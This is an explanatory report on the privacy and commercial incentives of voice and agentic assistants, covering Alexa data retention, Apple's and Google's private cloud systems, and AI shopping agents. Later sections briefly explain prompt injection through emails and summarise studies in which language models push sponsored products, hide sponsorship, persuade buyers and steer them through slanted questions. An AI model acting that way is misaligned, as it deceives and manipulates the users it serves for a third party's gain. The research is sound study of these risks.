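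A maker would face more difficulty if it promised that deletion was permanent and then kept the transcripts, since regulators can act on a false promise. The legal limit on keeping children's recordings applies regardless of what the maker discloses. A bystander who didn't know about false activations may have a wiretap claim regardless of what the registered user agreed to, though the court in *Garner* has not yet awarded damages to any bystander.

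For adults who register a device, American law mainly requires makers to be truthful. This gives makers a reason to explain their practices, and Amazon's privacy pages are much more detailed than they were in 2019. But a maker can stay truthful by promising less. For Alexa+, Amazon now discloses that it may keep text from a document after the user deletes it, so a customer who objects will find it hard to argue that Amazon misled them.

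## Can an assistant work without its maker keeping the data?

Makers have never needed to keep a request in order to answer it, but it is less clear whether they needed to receive it. The first Echo detected its wake word on the device and relied on Amazon's servers to recognize speech, and a cheap speaker in 2014 could hardly have worked any other way. Phones and home computers are now powerful enough to handle many requests themselves. For requests that still need a server, Apple and Google have built systems that they say answer a request without letting the company read or keep it.

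### What a device can do by itself

Processing speech on the device is the simplest protection, because a maker can't store, review or lose a recording it never receives. Siri already handles some requests this way. Apple says the Siri settings show whether a user's device processes what they say or sends the audio to Apple's servers.

The main limit is memory. In 2026 Apple introduced a language model for its devices with 20 billion parameters, which handles dictation and gives Siri a more expressive voice. A device normally has to load all of a model's parameters into working memory before using it. If each parameter took up half a byte, which is a plausible figure for a heavily compressed model, this one would need:

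20 billion × 0.5 bytes = 10 GB

That would fill most of a tablet's 12 GB of memory. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, where photos and apps are, and loads into memory only the 1 to 4 billion parameters that suit the request. At half a byte each, those take up 0.5 to 2 GB.

Even so, the model runs only on recent, expensive devices, such as the iPhone 17 Pro and Macs with at least 12 GB of memory. Other phones that support Apple's AI features use a model with 3 billion parameters, so people who can't afford the newest hardware get less from on-device processing.

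Local speech recognition no longer seems to sacrifice much quality. Apple's graders preferred the larger model's dictation to that of the company's previous system in 44.7% of cases, and preferred the old system's in 17.6%. On harder questions, the gap between device and server has probably widened, though Apple didn't publish a direct comparison of its new models. In text tests, graders preferred the new 3-billion-parameter on-device model to its predecessor by 45.6% to 23.3%, and the new server model to its predecessor by 64.7% to 8.7%.

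Home Assistant, free open-source software for controlling lights, heating and other devices, has a voice assistant that can run on a small computer in the house, so no company receives the audio. Users can choose a speech recogniser that works quickly on cheap hardware but handles only a limited set of commands, or one that can transcribe any sentence but needs a more powerful computer. Someone who mostly turns lights on and off loses little with the first. But the owner has to set up and maintain the system, which many people who buy an Echo would not want to do.

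Some requests need outside information however powerful the device is. A speaker can't work out tomorrow's weather, so it has to request the forecast for a particular place from a service. Cryptography can sometimes hide even which place it was. Apple describes a method called private information retrieval, which lets a device fetch a database entry without revealing to the server which one. Apple uses it for tasks such as finding a ready-made image to match a phrase.

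### How Private Cloud Compute handles a request

A messaging company can carry encrypted messages that it cannot read, because its servers only have to pass them on. But a server running a language model has to read a request to answer it. *Private Cloud Compute* sets out the design of a system of the same name, which Apple introduced in 2024 to try to let a server read requests without letting anyone at Apple read them.

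Suppose someone asks an iPhone to draft a reply to a long email from their landlord, and the task needs a larger model than the phone can run. Each Private Cloud Compute server has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and a matching private key, which decrypts it. The private key stays inside a security chip that is supposed to prevent it from being copied. The phone encrypts the email for a few specific servers whose certificates it has checked. The other machines in the data centre, which only direct traffic, can't decrypt the email.

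The phone also hides who is asking. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the user. The system that suggests servers to the phone therefore can't direct a chosen person's requests to a server that an attacker controls. The phone also encrypts each request for only a few servers, which further limits the damage. If there were 1,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 10 of them, an attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about 1% of requests.

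The server drafts the reply, returns it to the phone and deletes the email. Apple left out the usual tools for logging in to a server remotely and any general system for keeping logs. Only measurements that Apple specified in advance can leave the machine. The server also discards the key to its storage each time it restarts, which makes anything left there unreadable.

This depends on the server running the software Apple described, and a dishonest or careless company could quietly install a version that kept copies. To prevent this, Apple publishes a fingerprint of every version in a public log. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, and changing even one character produces a different code. Apple can add fingerprints to the log but cannot remove one without outsiders noticing. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and the phone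 checks this against the log and doesn't send the email if there is no match.

Apple also promises to publish the software behind each fingerprint so that researchers can examine it, but it allows itself up to 90 days to do so. Until then, phones may send data to software that no outsider has seen. A version that kept copies of that data could run during that time, though Apple would have left permanent evidence that the version existed.

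This is still a large improvement on a delete button. An expert can check much of what Apple says about these servers, whereas Alexa users before mid-2019 had no way to discover that Amazon had kept their transcripts. Apple users can also export a report of the requests their device has sent. Apple may still collect the approximate size of a request, how long it took and which feature made it, but it says this information contains none of the request's content and isn't linked to an account.

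### What outsiders have been able to check

In October 2024 Apple released a program that runs the server software on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can use it to inspect each version, check that the public log is consistent, and modify the software to see how it responds, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple also published the source code of some components. It offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider.

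Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious flaw in the program that prepares a server as it starts up. An attacker who could supply the server's configuration could use the flaw to write files with full control of the machine. The researcher who found it, whom Sentry names as Drinor, used it to redirect operational data from a test server to his own server. Apple paid him $150,000.

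This was a demonstration in Apple's research software, not an attack on users. It supports Apple's claim that outsiders can test the system, since Drinor could not have found the error this way if Apple had kept the software secret. But the faulty code was in software that Apple had published, so checking a server's software against the log would not necessarily have protected a phone, because the log can show which software a server runs but not whether it contains mistakes.

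Users still have to take some of the system on trust. Researchers can study the software at home but not the chips in Apple's data centres. Apple inspects and certifies this hardware while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also writes the iPhone software that blocks data from being sent to an unlisted server, and could change it in an update.

*PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, raises a different limit. A server can delete a request after answering it, but if the request is also used to train a model, that model would retain something of the data. Apple can therefore keep its promise only while it doesn't train on these requests. Apple says it does not use people's interactions or private data to train the models that run on these servers.

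### Google's version leaves more of the checking to Google

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Yagnik (2025) promised in *Private AI Compute* that not even Google could see the data. The first features to use the system were Magic Cue, which makes suggestions based on what the user is doing, and summaries in the Recorder app, both on Google's Pixel phones. Google's promise therefore applied to those features, not to everything people say to Gemini or Google Assistant.

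Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 85 working days of examination by a team of ten. The team found that someone who could compare the timing of traffic might, under particular conditions, work out which user had sent a request. Google replied that this would be difficult because so many people use the system at once. The reviewers also rated the flaw as hard to exploit.

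The most important difference from Apple's system is who checks the servers. An iPhone compares a server's software with a public log before sending anything. A Pixel phone encrypts its request with a key that Google built into the phone's software. A Google system called Borg Prime then checks whether a server is running approved software, and the request can be decrypted only for a server that passes. Google published fingerprints of the software, but at the time of the review it had not yet let outside experts inspect the evidence that its servers run those versions, though it said it planned to.

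Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design gives strong protection against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose users' data if it decided to. They considered this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips could add a way to copy the data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's chips. In theory, a server could compute an answer while the data stays encrypted, but for a modern language model this would require millions to billions of times more computing than is practical. The claim that "not even Google" can see the data is therefore too strong, and is more accurate for Google's staff than for the company.

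The review also left out an important layer, the AMD processor feature SEV-SNP. Google's system relies on it to encrypt a program's memory so that the server's operator cannot read it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In November 2026 researchers published two attacks on this feature. The first, Mior, let them read and alter the protected memory and forge the signed report of which software was running. Its memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

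To use Mior, an attacker needs deep control of a server, including the firmware that starts it, so an ordinary criminal on the internet couldn't use it. But this feature is meant to protect users from the people who control the server. The researchers tested the attacks in a laboratory, and there is no report of anyone using them against Private AI Compute. AMD has prepared fixes, some of which server makers still have to distribute.

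### Where a request to Siri goes in 2026

In January 2026, Google and Apple jointly announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini (Google, 2026). Apple had decided that Google's technology was "the most capable foundation" for them. In June, Apple introduced the result, Siri AI, and said users would get a test version later in the year (Apple, 2026).

Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, and the index it uses for this stays on the device. Someone who asks for a hotel confirmation number from an old email doesn't have to let Apple copy their mailbox. Depending on the task, Apple's software then uses one of five models, which Apple built with Google:

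| Model | Where it runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Everyday tasks that need no server |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices with more memory | Dictation and expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own servers | Most requests that need a server |
| ADM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own servers | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and using other software to complete tasks |

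An assistant can use Google's models without sending requests to Gemini. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said that Apple uses neither the models Google offers its customers nor Google's systems for delivering them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). He also said that Siri doesn't rely on Google Search.

In the last row of the table, the request does reach a building that Google runs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple controls the software on these servers, and its devices will send data only to software it has approved. The hardware comes from NVIDIA, Intel and Google, so users must trust more companies. But where a compromised part could leak data, Apple requires proof from at least two independent suppliers, so one dishonest supplier shouldn't be enough to expose the data. These servers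 use Intel's memory protection, not the AMD feature that Mior defeats.

Apple acknowledged in June that the servers in Google's data centres did not yet have all the protections and would get them gradually during the summer preview. It promised to publish the servers' software and give researchers access to working machines.

Apple also began asking for permission before some features send data to Google's cloud. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, connected the prompt with the expansion of Private Cloud Compute, but Cult of Mac wrote that it concerned a few other features and had nothing to do with Siri AI. If two publications that specialise in Apple can't agree on what the prompt covers, most users are unlikely to know. The prompt is still better notice than a line in a privacy policy, because people see it just before they use the feature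 and can refuse.

Apple's promise not to keep requests doesn't cover everything people say to Siri. Its September 2026 terms apply that promise to Private Cloud Compute. Under its Siri terms, which date from February and predate Siri AI, Apple stores transcripts by default for up to two years and may use them to improve speech recognition. The two documents don't make clear what happens to a request that begins in Siri and ends on a Private Cloud Compute server.

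### Learning from less speech

Apple's private servers show that a maker can answer requests without keeping them, so the remaining reason to keep them is to improve the assistant. A maker can do this in several ways that use less of its users' speech, but each is incomplete.

The most direct alternative to keeping everyone's data is to collect samples from people who agree. Apple has collected Siri audio this way since the 2019 scandal over its reviewers. Under its October 2026 terms, Apple may store everything these users say to Siri, along with Siri's replies. Apple's *Translation & Privacy* mentions a further opt-in called "Improve Siri & Apple Intelligence", which suggests that Apple wants similar samples from its newer system. A maker can also pay volunteers to fill gaps in these samples.

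Synthetic speech requires no recordings of users. A program reads sentences aloud in many voices, and because the maker already has the text, nobody needs to transcribe the audio. This is a cheap way to teach a recogniser unusual names. But synthetic speech can't easily imitate a toddler or three people talking over a running tap, so a recogniser trained mostly on it is likely to do worse in a real kitchen.

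Federated learning trains the model on real recordings that stay on the user's device. Each phone adjusts its own copy of the model and sends the maker only the changes to the parameters, which the maker averages. If three phones calculated changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01 for one parameter, the maker would raise it by 0.01. The changes can still reveal something about the recordings, so the maker should ensure that no one can see one phone's changes before they are combined with those from many others.

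The harder problem is that nobody has labelled the recordings, so a phone can learn from a mistake only if the user notices and corrects it.

A maker can also collect statistics instead of speech. Apple says it may use "privacy preserving techniques" to study overall trends among people who share analytics from their devices. In one well-known technique of this kind, each device adds chance to its answer. Suppose a maker wants to know how many people's devices misheard a certain phrase. Each device flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it reports "yes" or "no" at random. No single report proves anything about its owner, but the maker can still estimate the total:

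share of "yes" reports = 0.5 × true share + 0.25

If 30% of reports are "yes", the true share is about 10%. With 10,000 devices, the typical error in this estimate is about 0.9 percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes. With 100 devices it is about 9 points, nearly as large as the 10% the maker is trying to measure. This kind of privacy therefore has little effect on accuracy when a maker studies its users as a whole, but it makes estimates much less reliable for small groups, such as speakers of a minority dialect, whose speech assistants often already recognize least accurately.

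There is less evidence on how much accuracy a real assistant loses. Apple says it trained its 2026 models on public, licensed and purchased material, synthetic data and recordings from dedicated studies, without its users' interactions. Its graders clearly preferred the resulting dictation, so a maker can improve speech recognition substantially without training on its users' requests. But Apple compared the new model only with its older system. To measure how the restriction affected accuracy, it would have to train the same model again with users' recordings included, and it has published no such test.

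### Did privacy hold Siri back?

Apple promoted Siri as the private assistant, but for years critics of its approach could point out that many people found Siri less capable than its competitors. If privacy was the cause, users who want a good assistant have to accept more data collection.

The history of the models suggests that privacy was not the main cause. Apple's server models of 2025 and 2026 both ran on Private Cloud Compute, under the same rules against keeping requests, yet Apple's own graders preferred the newer one by more than seven to one. That margin is too large for a little favouritism to explain.

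Amazon kept Alexa recordings by default for a decade, but the old Alexa could only follow a fixed list of commands, and no number of recordings would have changed that. It became more flexible when Amazon rebuilt it on large language models, as Apple later did with Siri.

Protecting privacy did make Apple's work harder, though. Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips, and Apple's most capable model needs NVIDIA's. Apple could not offer that model privately until it extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's graders' satisfaction with the top model's text answers was about 10% higher than with the next model's. That difference roughly measures what users would miss if Apple had kept to its own chips, but it leaves out the years of engineering that the private servers required.

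Apple may also benefit indirectly from the data of Google's users, because its models build on Google's technology and Google uses some of its users' conversations to improve its AI. Neither company has said how much those conversations contributed. If they contributed a lot, Apple's example shows that one maker can do without its own users' data, but not that every maker could.

Amazon would have more to lose than Apple from adopting this design. It runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so it could probably build similar servers for Alexa+. But if those servers deleted each request and couldn't identify the sender, Amazon couldn't add the requests to the profiles it uses to choose ads. It would still learn a good deal about its customers from their orders, because it needs to know what to send and where.

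## What changes when an assistant can act on a user's behalf?

An assistant that only answers questions can serve its maker by keeping the speech it picks up or by slanting its answers. An agentic assistant can also spend the user's money, book a repairer to visit the house or change an appointment. Amazon, Apple and Google were all offering or preparing such assistants by late 2026.

Outsiders have published few measurements of these products. Most of the evidence comes from Amazon's own descriptions, an audit of similar browser tools and experiments on language models.

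### What the assistants can read and do

Alexa+ can read the emails, documents, photos and messages that customers share with it. In an example from Amazon, a parent forwards emails from the children's school and asks Alexa to add every early dismissal to the calendar. Alexa+ also draws on Amazon's records of what customers have bought, watched and listened to, where their parcels go and how they like to pay.

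Alexa+ can book restaurants through OpenTable, order meals from Uber Eats and buy groceries from Amazon's own shops. Amazon also says that the assistant will navigate websites on its own to complete a task, with "no need to supervise or intervene".

Alexa for Shopping, a related assistant in Amazon's app and on its website, replaced a chatbot called Rufus in May 2026. According to Amazon, it can perform more than 100 everyday actions, such as skipping a delivery or tracking a refund, and can buy some products from other companies' shops with the customer's Amazon payment details. Amazon has kept adding ways to reach its assistants. In October, *Introducing all-new Amazon Alexa Tablets* (Keith, 2026) announced tablets with Alexa+ built in. In November, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon* (Tate, 2026) reported that some Americans would be able to shop by text message.

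Google's Gemini can read a user's Gmail and calendar if the user connects them. Google also built Project Mariner, a browser agent that could order groceries, fill in forms and book flights (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). Apple's Siri AI can search messages, emails and photos, and its most capable model can operate other software to complete tasks.

The three makers' products increasingly do the same things, but the makers earn money in different ways. Amazon has the most direct conflict of interest because it runs the shop where its assistant makes most of its purchases.

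### Buying at a target price

In November 2025 Amazon introduced Auto Buy, which orders a product when its price falls to a level the customer has set. Suppose a customer looking at a $100 pair of headphones tells the assistant to buy them at 30% off. Modern Retail's *Amazon’s shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* explains that the customer must first confirm the price and tick a box. The assistant then checks the price every 30 minutes. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts* adds that a request stays active for up to six months. If the price reaches $70, the assistant orders the headphones and notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel.

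| Step | Data the assistant uses | What it decides | Where Amazon's interest could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The account, the product and the target price | Which product and price the customer means | An advertiser may have paid Amazon to show the customer this product |
| Waiting | The current price | Whether the price has reached the target | Amazon has learned a price at which this person will buy |
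| Order | Prime membership, default payment method and default address | To buy now, from Amazon's warehouse | Another shop may charge less |
| Cancellation | Whether the customer has cancelled | Whether to go ahead with the order | Amazon keeps the sale if the customer has forgotten the request or no longer wants the headphones |

The customer can still get a good deal. *Alexa for Shopping can now auto-buy items when prices drop* (Volvoikar, 2026) describes Auto Buy as one of the more promising uses of AI in consumer technology because it helps people spend less on things they were going to buy anyway. But the article notes that it requires a Prime membership and covers only items that Amazon ships from its own warehouses. The assistant waits for Amazon's price to fall, even if the customer could buy the same headphones for $65 elsewhere that day.

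Coupons may create a similar problem. Cobalt_Blue_FF (2026) writes on the bargain-hunting site Slickdeals that coupons don't apply to Auto Buy purchases. A forum post is weak evidence of Amazon's terms, but if this one is right, a customer with a $10 coupon could buy $78 headphones for $68 while the assistant kept waiting for the price to drop to $70.

The target price itself is valuable information. Shops normally have to guess what people would pay, but Auto Buy customers state a figure and agree to pay it. Suppose 1,000 people are waiting for the headphones at $70 and another 200 at $65, and each pair costs the seller $50. The seller's profit would be:

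at $70: 1,000 × ($70 − $50) = $20,000

at $65: 1,200 × ($65 − $50) = $18,000

A seller who knew this would stop at $70, and the other 200 people would go without. Knowing it could also lead a seller to cut the price from $100 in the first place, which would please the 1,000. There is no public evidence that Amazon uses these targets to set prices or shows them to sellers.

However, Amazon supplies software to both sides of the sale. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes an assistant that can monitor a seller's business and adjust prices around the clock, within limits the seller sets. A shopper who buys through Amazon's assistant would want to know what, if anything, Amazon shares with the seller's assistant.

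With Auto Buy, the assistant makes the purchase, but the customer has already chosen the product and the price. Scheduled Actions gives the assistant more choice. If a parent asks for healthy children's snacks every month, the assistant decides which ones to put in the cart, but the parent still has to check out. In the oven repair that Amazon uses to advertise Alexa+, the assistant both finds the repairer and arranges the visit. An assistant that favoured a business for its maker's benefit could do the most damage there, since nobody would review the choice before it took effect.

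### How the earlier failures change

**A false activation can lead to an unwanted order.** Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+* lists "Place my order" and "Check out my cart" as commands. People say similar things in conversation and on television. Suppose one in 10,000 false activations led to an order. At 2.4 false activations a month, the rate that emerged in *Garner v. Amazon*, one device would place an unwanted order about once in 350 years, but 10 million devices would place about 29,000 a year.

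The one-in-10,000 figure is only an assumption, and customers can protect themselves. Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa* describes a spoken code for purchases, voice recognition and a setting that turns off voice purchasing. Voice recognition works only for customers who let Amazon save their recordings. The code doesn't require saved recordings, but anyone in the room can hear it.

Misunderstood requests may cause more trouble than false activations. Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* describes a test in which the reviewer asked Alexa+ to order an Uber, and it got both his home address and his destination wrong. It gave the right home address when he asked for it, and it handled a restaurant booking and a complicated recurring calendar entry without trouble. The old Alexa could also misunderstand an address, but the user usually just heard a forecast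 for the wrong place.

The new assistants use a person's past requests to decide what to say and do next. Amazon used to keep those requests mostly so that users could replay them and engineers could learn from them. In an example from Amazon, someone asks an Echo about detergent for a Bosch dishwasher and later types an error code into the shopping app. The assistant already has the make of the machine on record, so it can explain the code. Amazon says that conversations and preferences "flow in both directions" between its shop and its Alexa devices.

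This is useful, and Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* notes that it depends heavily on Amazon keeping people's shopping and conversation history. The memory can include family members, pets and dietary needs. Users can ask the assistant what it remembers about them, which is easier than searching through years of recordings. But a detail someone typed on a phone may now come up on a kitchen speaker in front of the family.

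Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* advises people not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they don't want Amazon to use it for the purposes described in its privacy documents. People can follow this advice when they ask for paper towels, but it is much harder to follow when they forward a long email, which may contain a diagnosis or a bank balance far down in the text.

**The bystander can now be anyone who writes to the user.** An Echo can record only people near it, but a parent can forward Alexa+ an email from a teacher who may live in another town and not know that the parent uses it. The email may name other people's children. The law may protect the teacher and these children less than it protects a recorded guest. The bystanders in *Garner* relied on laws against intercepting private conversations, but a parent who forwards an email received it properly and chose to share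 it.

People who write to the user can also affect what the assistant does. A language model reads both its user's instructions and the contents of an email as text, and it can mistake the email's contents for instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a message to exploit this. Voice assistants were already open to commands from other people, such as a guest shouting "Alexa, buy batteries" at a speaker, but email lets a stranger reach thousands of users at once.

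**A biased suggestion can become a purchase.** When Dash and colleagues tested the old Alexa, it put its chosen product in the cart, where the shopper could still reject it. If an assistant completes the purchase, the shopper may see the product for the first time when it arrives. This matters more if the assistant favours sponsors, which researchers have begun to test.

### What browser assistants collect

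In *Big Help or Big Brother?*, Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025) audited ten AI assistants that people can add to the Chrome browser. They decrypted a laptop's traffic while using it to visit 20 websites with each assistant. Ten of the sites were private, such as email and banking, and the researchers logged in to these with their own accounts. They asked the assistant to summarise each page and then to answer a question about the page.

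Several assistants sent their makers the contents of private pages, including whole email threads and medical records from a university health portal. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what the researchers typed into forms, including a Social Security number on the US tax agency's refund page.

Some of this was necessary, because an assistant that runs on a server can't summarise a medical record without receiving it. The form entries are harder to justify, as is the data some assistants sent to other companies. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Merlin and another assistant, Sider, also sent it identifiers that could link a person's activity.

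Two assistants showed that makers could collect less data. Perplexity sent only the page's address to its server, which then tried to fetch the page, so it never received pages behind a login and couldn't summarise them. Wiseone asked for permission on each new website. Vekaria and colleagues also found that none of the ten assistants monitored ordinary scrolling and clicking when not in use, although some responded automatically to web searches.

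The team then tested whether the assistants built profiles of users. They ran searches revealing that the user was a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding, then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about him. Four assistants got all five traits right and used this information to suggest holiday activities. Some of the answers may have been guesses, because two of the four, Sider and Monica, also answered "yes" about age and interests in a control test that had revealed nothing about the user.

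Most of these tools came from much smaller companies than Amazon, Apple or Google, so the audit provides little evidence about how Alexa+, Gemini or Siri handle data. But it does show how much an assistant can collect once it can read any page its user is reading.

### Do language models favour sponsors?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as flight-booking assistants. Each model's standing instructions encouraged but didn't require it to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. A customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

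Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These differences suggest that training matters a great deal. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

On average, the models in Wu and colleagues' study recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. This is defensible, since paying a few hundred dollars more hurts a rich person less. But the models had to infer wealth from details such as the customer's job, while a shop's assistant may have years of the customer's orders to infer it from.

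In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. When models mentioned it, they never gave false details about either flight, but on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time. Telling a model to act only in the customer's interest often helped. With GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, it often had the opposite effect, raising their rates of recommending the sponsored flight above 90%.

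In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. The ten recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the rate for the two OpenAI models from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy and very effective defence for someone who is reading the answer, but someone who has asked an assistant to buy without supervision won't be there to do it.

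A table also wouldn't help if the problem were the product itself. Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, expensive loans, and then had a customer describe money trouble. The ten open models promoted a lender in 96% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

Both studies measured how models respond when a maker instructs them to favour sponsors. They show that a maker wouldn't need to retrain a model to get this behaviour, because a few sentences that the user never sees could be enough. Neither shows that Amazon, Google or Apple gives its assistant such instructions.

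*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations. The researchers asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose an ebook to keep. They had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some readers used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models.

| How the shop promoted the sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
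|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot tried to persuade people. Ad labels didn't reduce the chatbot's influence by a statistically significant amount, and they may also fail to reduce the influence of spoken ads, where a listener hears the label at most once.

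The readers seemed to have little regret about their choices. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book, those whom a chatbot had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others. After the researchers explained which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Studies rarely measure how people react to such a plain disclosure, and here most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the rest, whereas a real advertiser might pay most to promote the products that earn it the most per sale.

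An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones, A and B. Each has a score out of 10 for three features, and each simulated buyer gives the features different weights. The value of a pair to a buyer is:

value = sum of (weight × score ÷ 10) − (price − lowest price) ÷ 400

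One buyer gives a weight of 0.68 to the feature on which A is best, 0.22 to comfort and 0.10 to battery life. A scores 9 on that feature, 4 on comfort and 6 on battery life, and costs $103. B scores 4, 10 and 6, and costs $114.

A: 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.760

B: 0.68 × 0.4 + 0.22 × 1.0 + 0.10 × 0.6 − 11 ÷ 400 ≈ 0.525

A is clearly better for this buyer. But if the assistant asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more, the buyer truthfully answers "comfort", and the assistant recommends B.

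Li tested this in 40 simulated cases, using the same language model to ask the questions and then, in a separate session that didn't reveal which product was sponsored, to make the recommendation. When the questioner was instructed to leave out the rival product's main strength, the sponsored product was recommended 70% of the time, up from 40% with neutral questions. The rate stayed at 40% when Li told the questioner only that the platform would benefit from a sale and that the questioner should stay helpful. In this small test, a mild commercial incentive alone did not bias the recommendations.

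### Can a shop steer somebody else's agent?

An agent from a company with no stake in the sale may be less likely to choose sponsored products, but a shop can still influence its choice. Allouah and colleagues built an imitation shop and randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were all less likely to choose a product marked "Sponsored", but more likely to choose one marked "Overall Pick", a label that the shop itself awards.

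Position mattered too. The researchers fitted a model in which each advantage adds to a product's score, and the odds of the agent choosing the product rise exponentially with that score. For GPT-4.1, the top row added 1.045 and the first column 1.122, compared with the bottom row and last column:

e^(1.045 + 1.122) ≈ 8.7

GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to choose the same product when it appeared in the top left corner as when it appeared in the bottom right. Claude and Gemini also favoured the top row but preferred other columns. Telling an agent to ignore position didn't help much. Sellers could also influence the agents. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

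Better reasoning may reduce some of these biases. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected agents' choices mainly when they used less reasoning. But *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that six leading models that operated software through its on-screen interface were highly susceptible to nudges, such as preselected options. Reasoning changed which nudges worked but didn't remove the problem. Reasoning also costs money, so a maker that pays for it has a reason to use less than its customers would want.

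### Where the comparison with speakers fails

Agents need more data than smart speakers to do what people ask. Amazon never needed to keep a question about the weather, but to buy headphones at $70 in March, it must keep the target price, the payment method and the address until then. Many people also want an assistant to remember things. The Consumer Reports reviewer uploaded his mother's apple pie recipe and was disappointed two weeks later when Alexa+ at first couldn't find it. Keeping data for months can therefore pass the test of necessity, which indefinite storage of old voice requests failed. Once the headphones have arrived, though, Amazon no longer needs the target price, and it never needed to use that price for advertising.

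Subscriptions could bring the maker's interests closer to the user's. Someone who pays $19.99 a month for Alexa+ can cancel if it keeps recommending bad products. But Prime members get Alexa+ free, and the Consumer Reports reviewer still saw ads that filled his Echo Show's whole screen. Shopping is also worth a lot to Amazon. Modern Retail reports that in 2025 Amazon expected Rufus to bring in more than $10 billion of additional sales a year. About 42 million people would have to pay the full price of Alexa+ to produce the same revenue:

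$10 billion ÷ ($19.99 × 12) ≈ 42 million

Much of the money from those sales goes to the businesses that make and sell the products, so it isn't all profit for Amazon. But Amazon still has an interest in what its customers buy, even when they pay for a subscription.

The most important difference is that actions leave evidence users can see. Users can't see when a deletion fails, but if their assistant buys the wrong headphones, they get a notification, a charge and a parcel. Customers will catch many mistakes this way, and Amazon has a good reason to prevent these mistakes because it has to deal with the returns.

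Those traces help less when the purchase looks reasonable. An order history lists what the assistant bought but not the better product it passed over, and even a full transcript may not reveal the problem. Li had another language model review 20 of the conversations in which the questioner had left out the rival's main strength. The model rated every recommendation consistent with what the buyer had said, although five of the buyers had ended up with a clearly worse product. It detected the problem only when it also assessed whether the assistant had asked about the features that mattered.

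## What oversight does the record support for these assistants?

The record supports checks that don't depend on the makers' word, and a duty for makers to tell users when they haven't kept a promise. Most of the known failures lasted for years because people outside the company couldn't see them. In one case, the company knew about the fault but didn't tell its users.

| Failure | Who brought it to light | How long it had lasted | What could have found it sooner |
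|---|---|---|---|
| False activations | Researchers, who measured them in 2019 and 2020; Amazon had already said they happened | About five years, counting from the first Echo | Independent measurement |
| Undisclosed human review | Journalists in 2019, with help from reviewers | No start date is public; at most about five years for Alexa | Protection for whistleblowers |
| Transcripts that survived deletion | Journalists in May 2019; Amazon then confirmed it | No start date is public; at most about five years | Proof of deletion |
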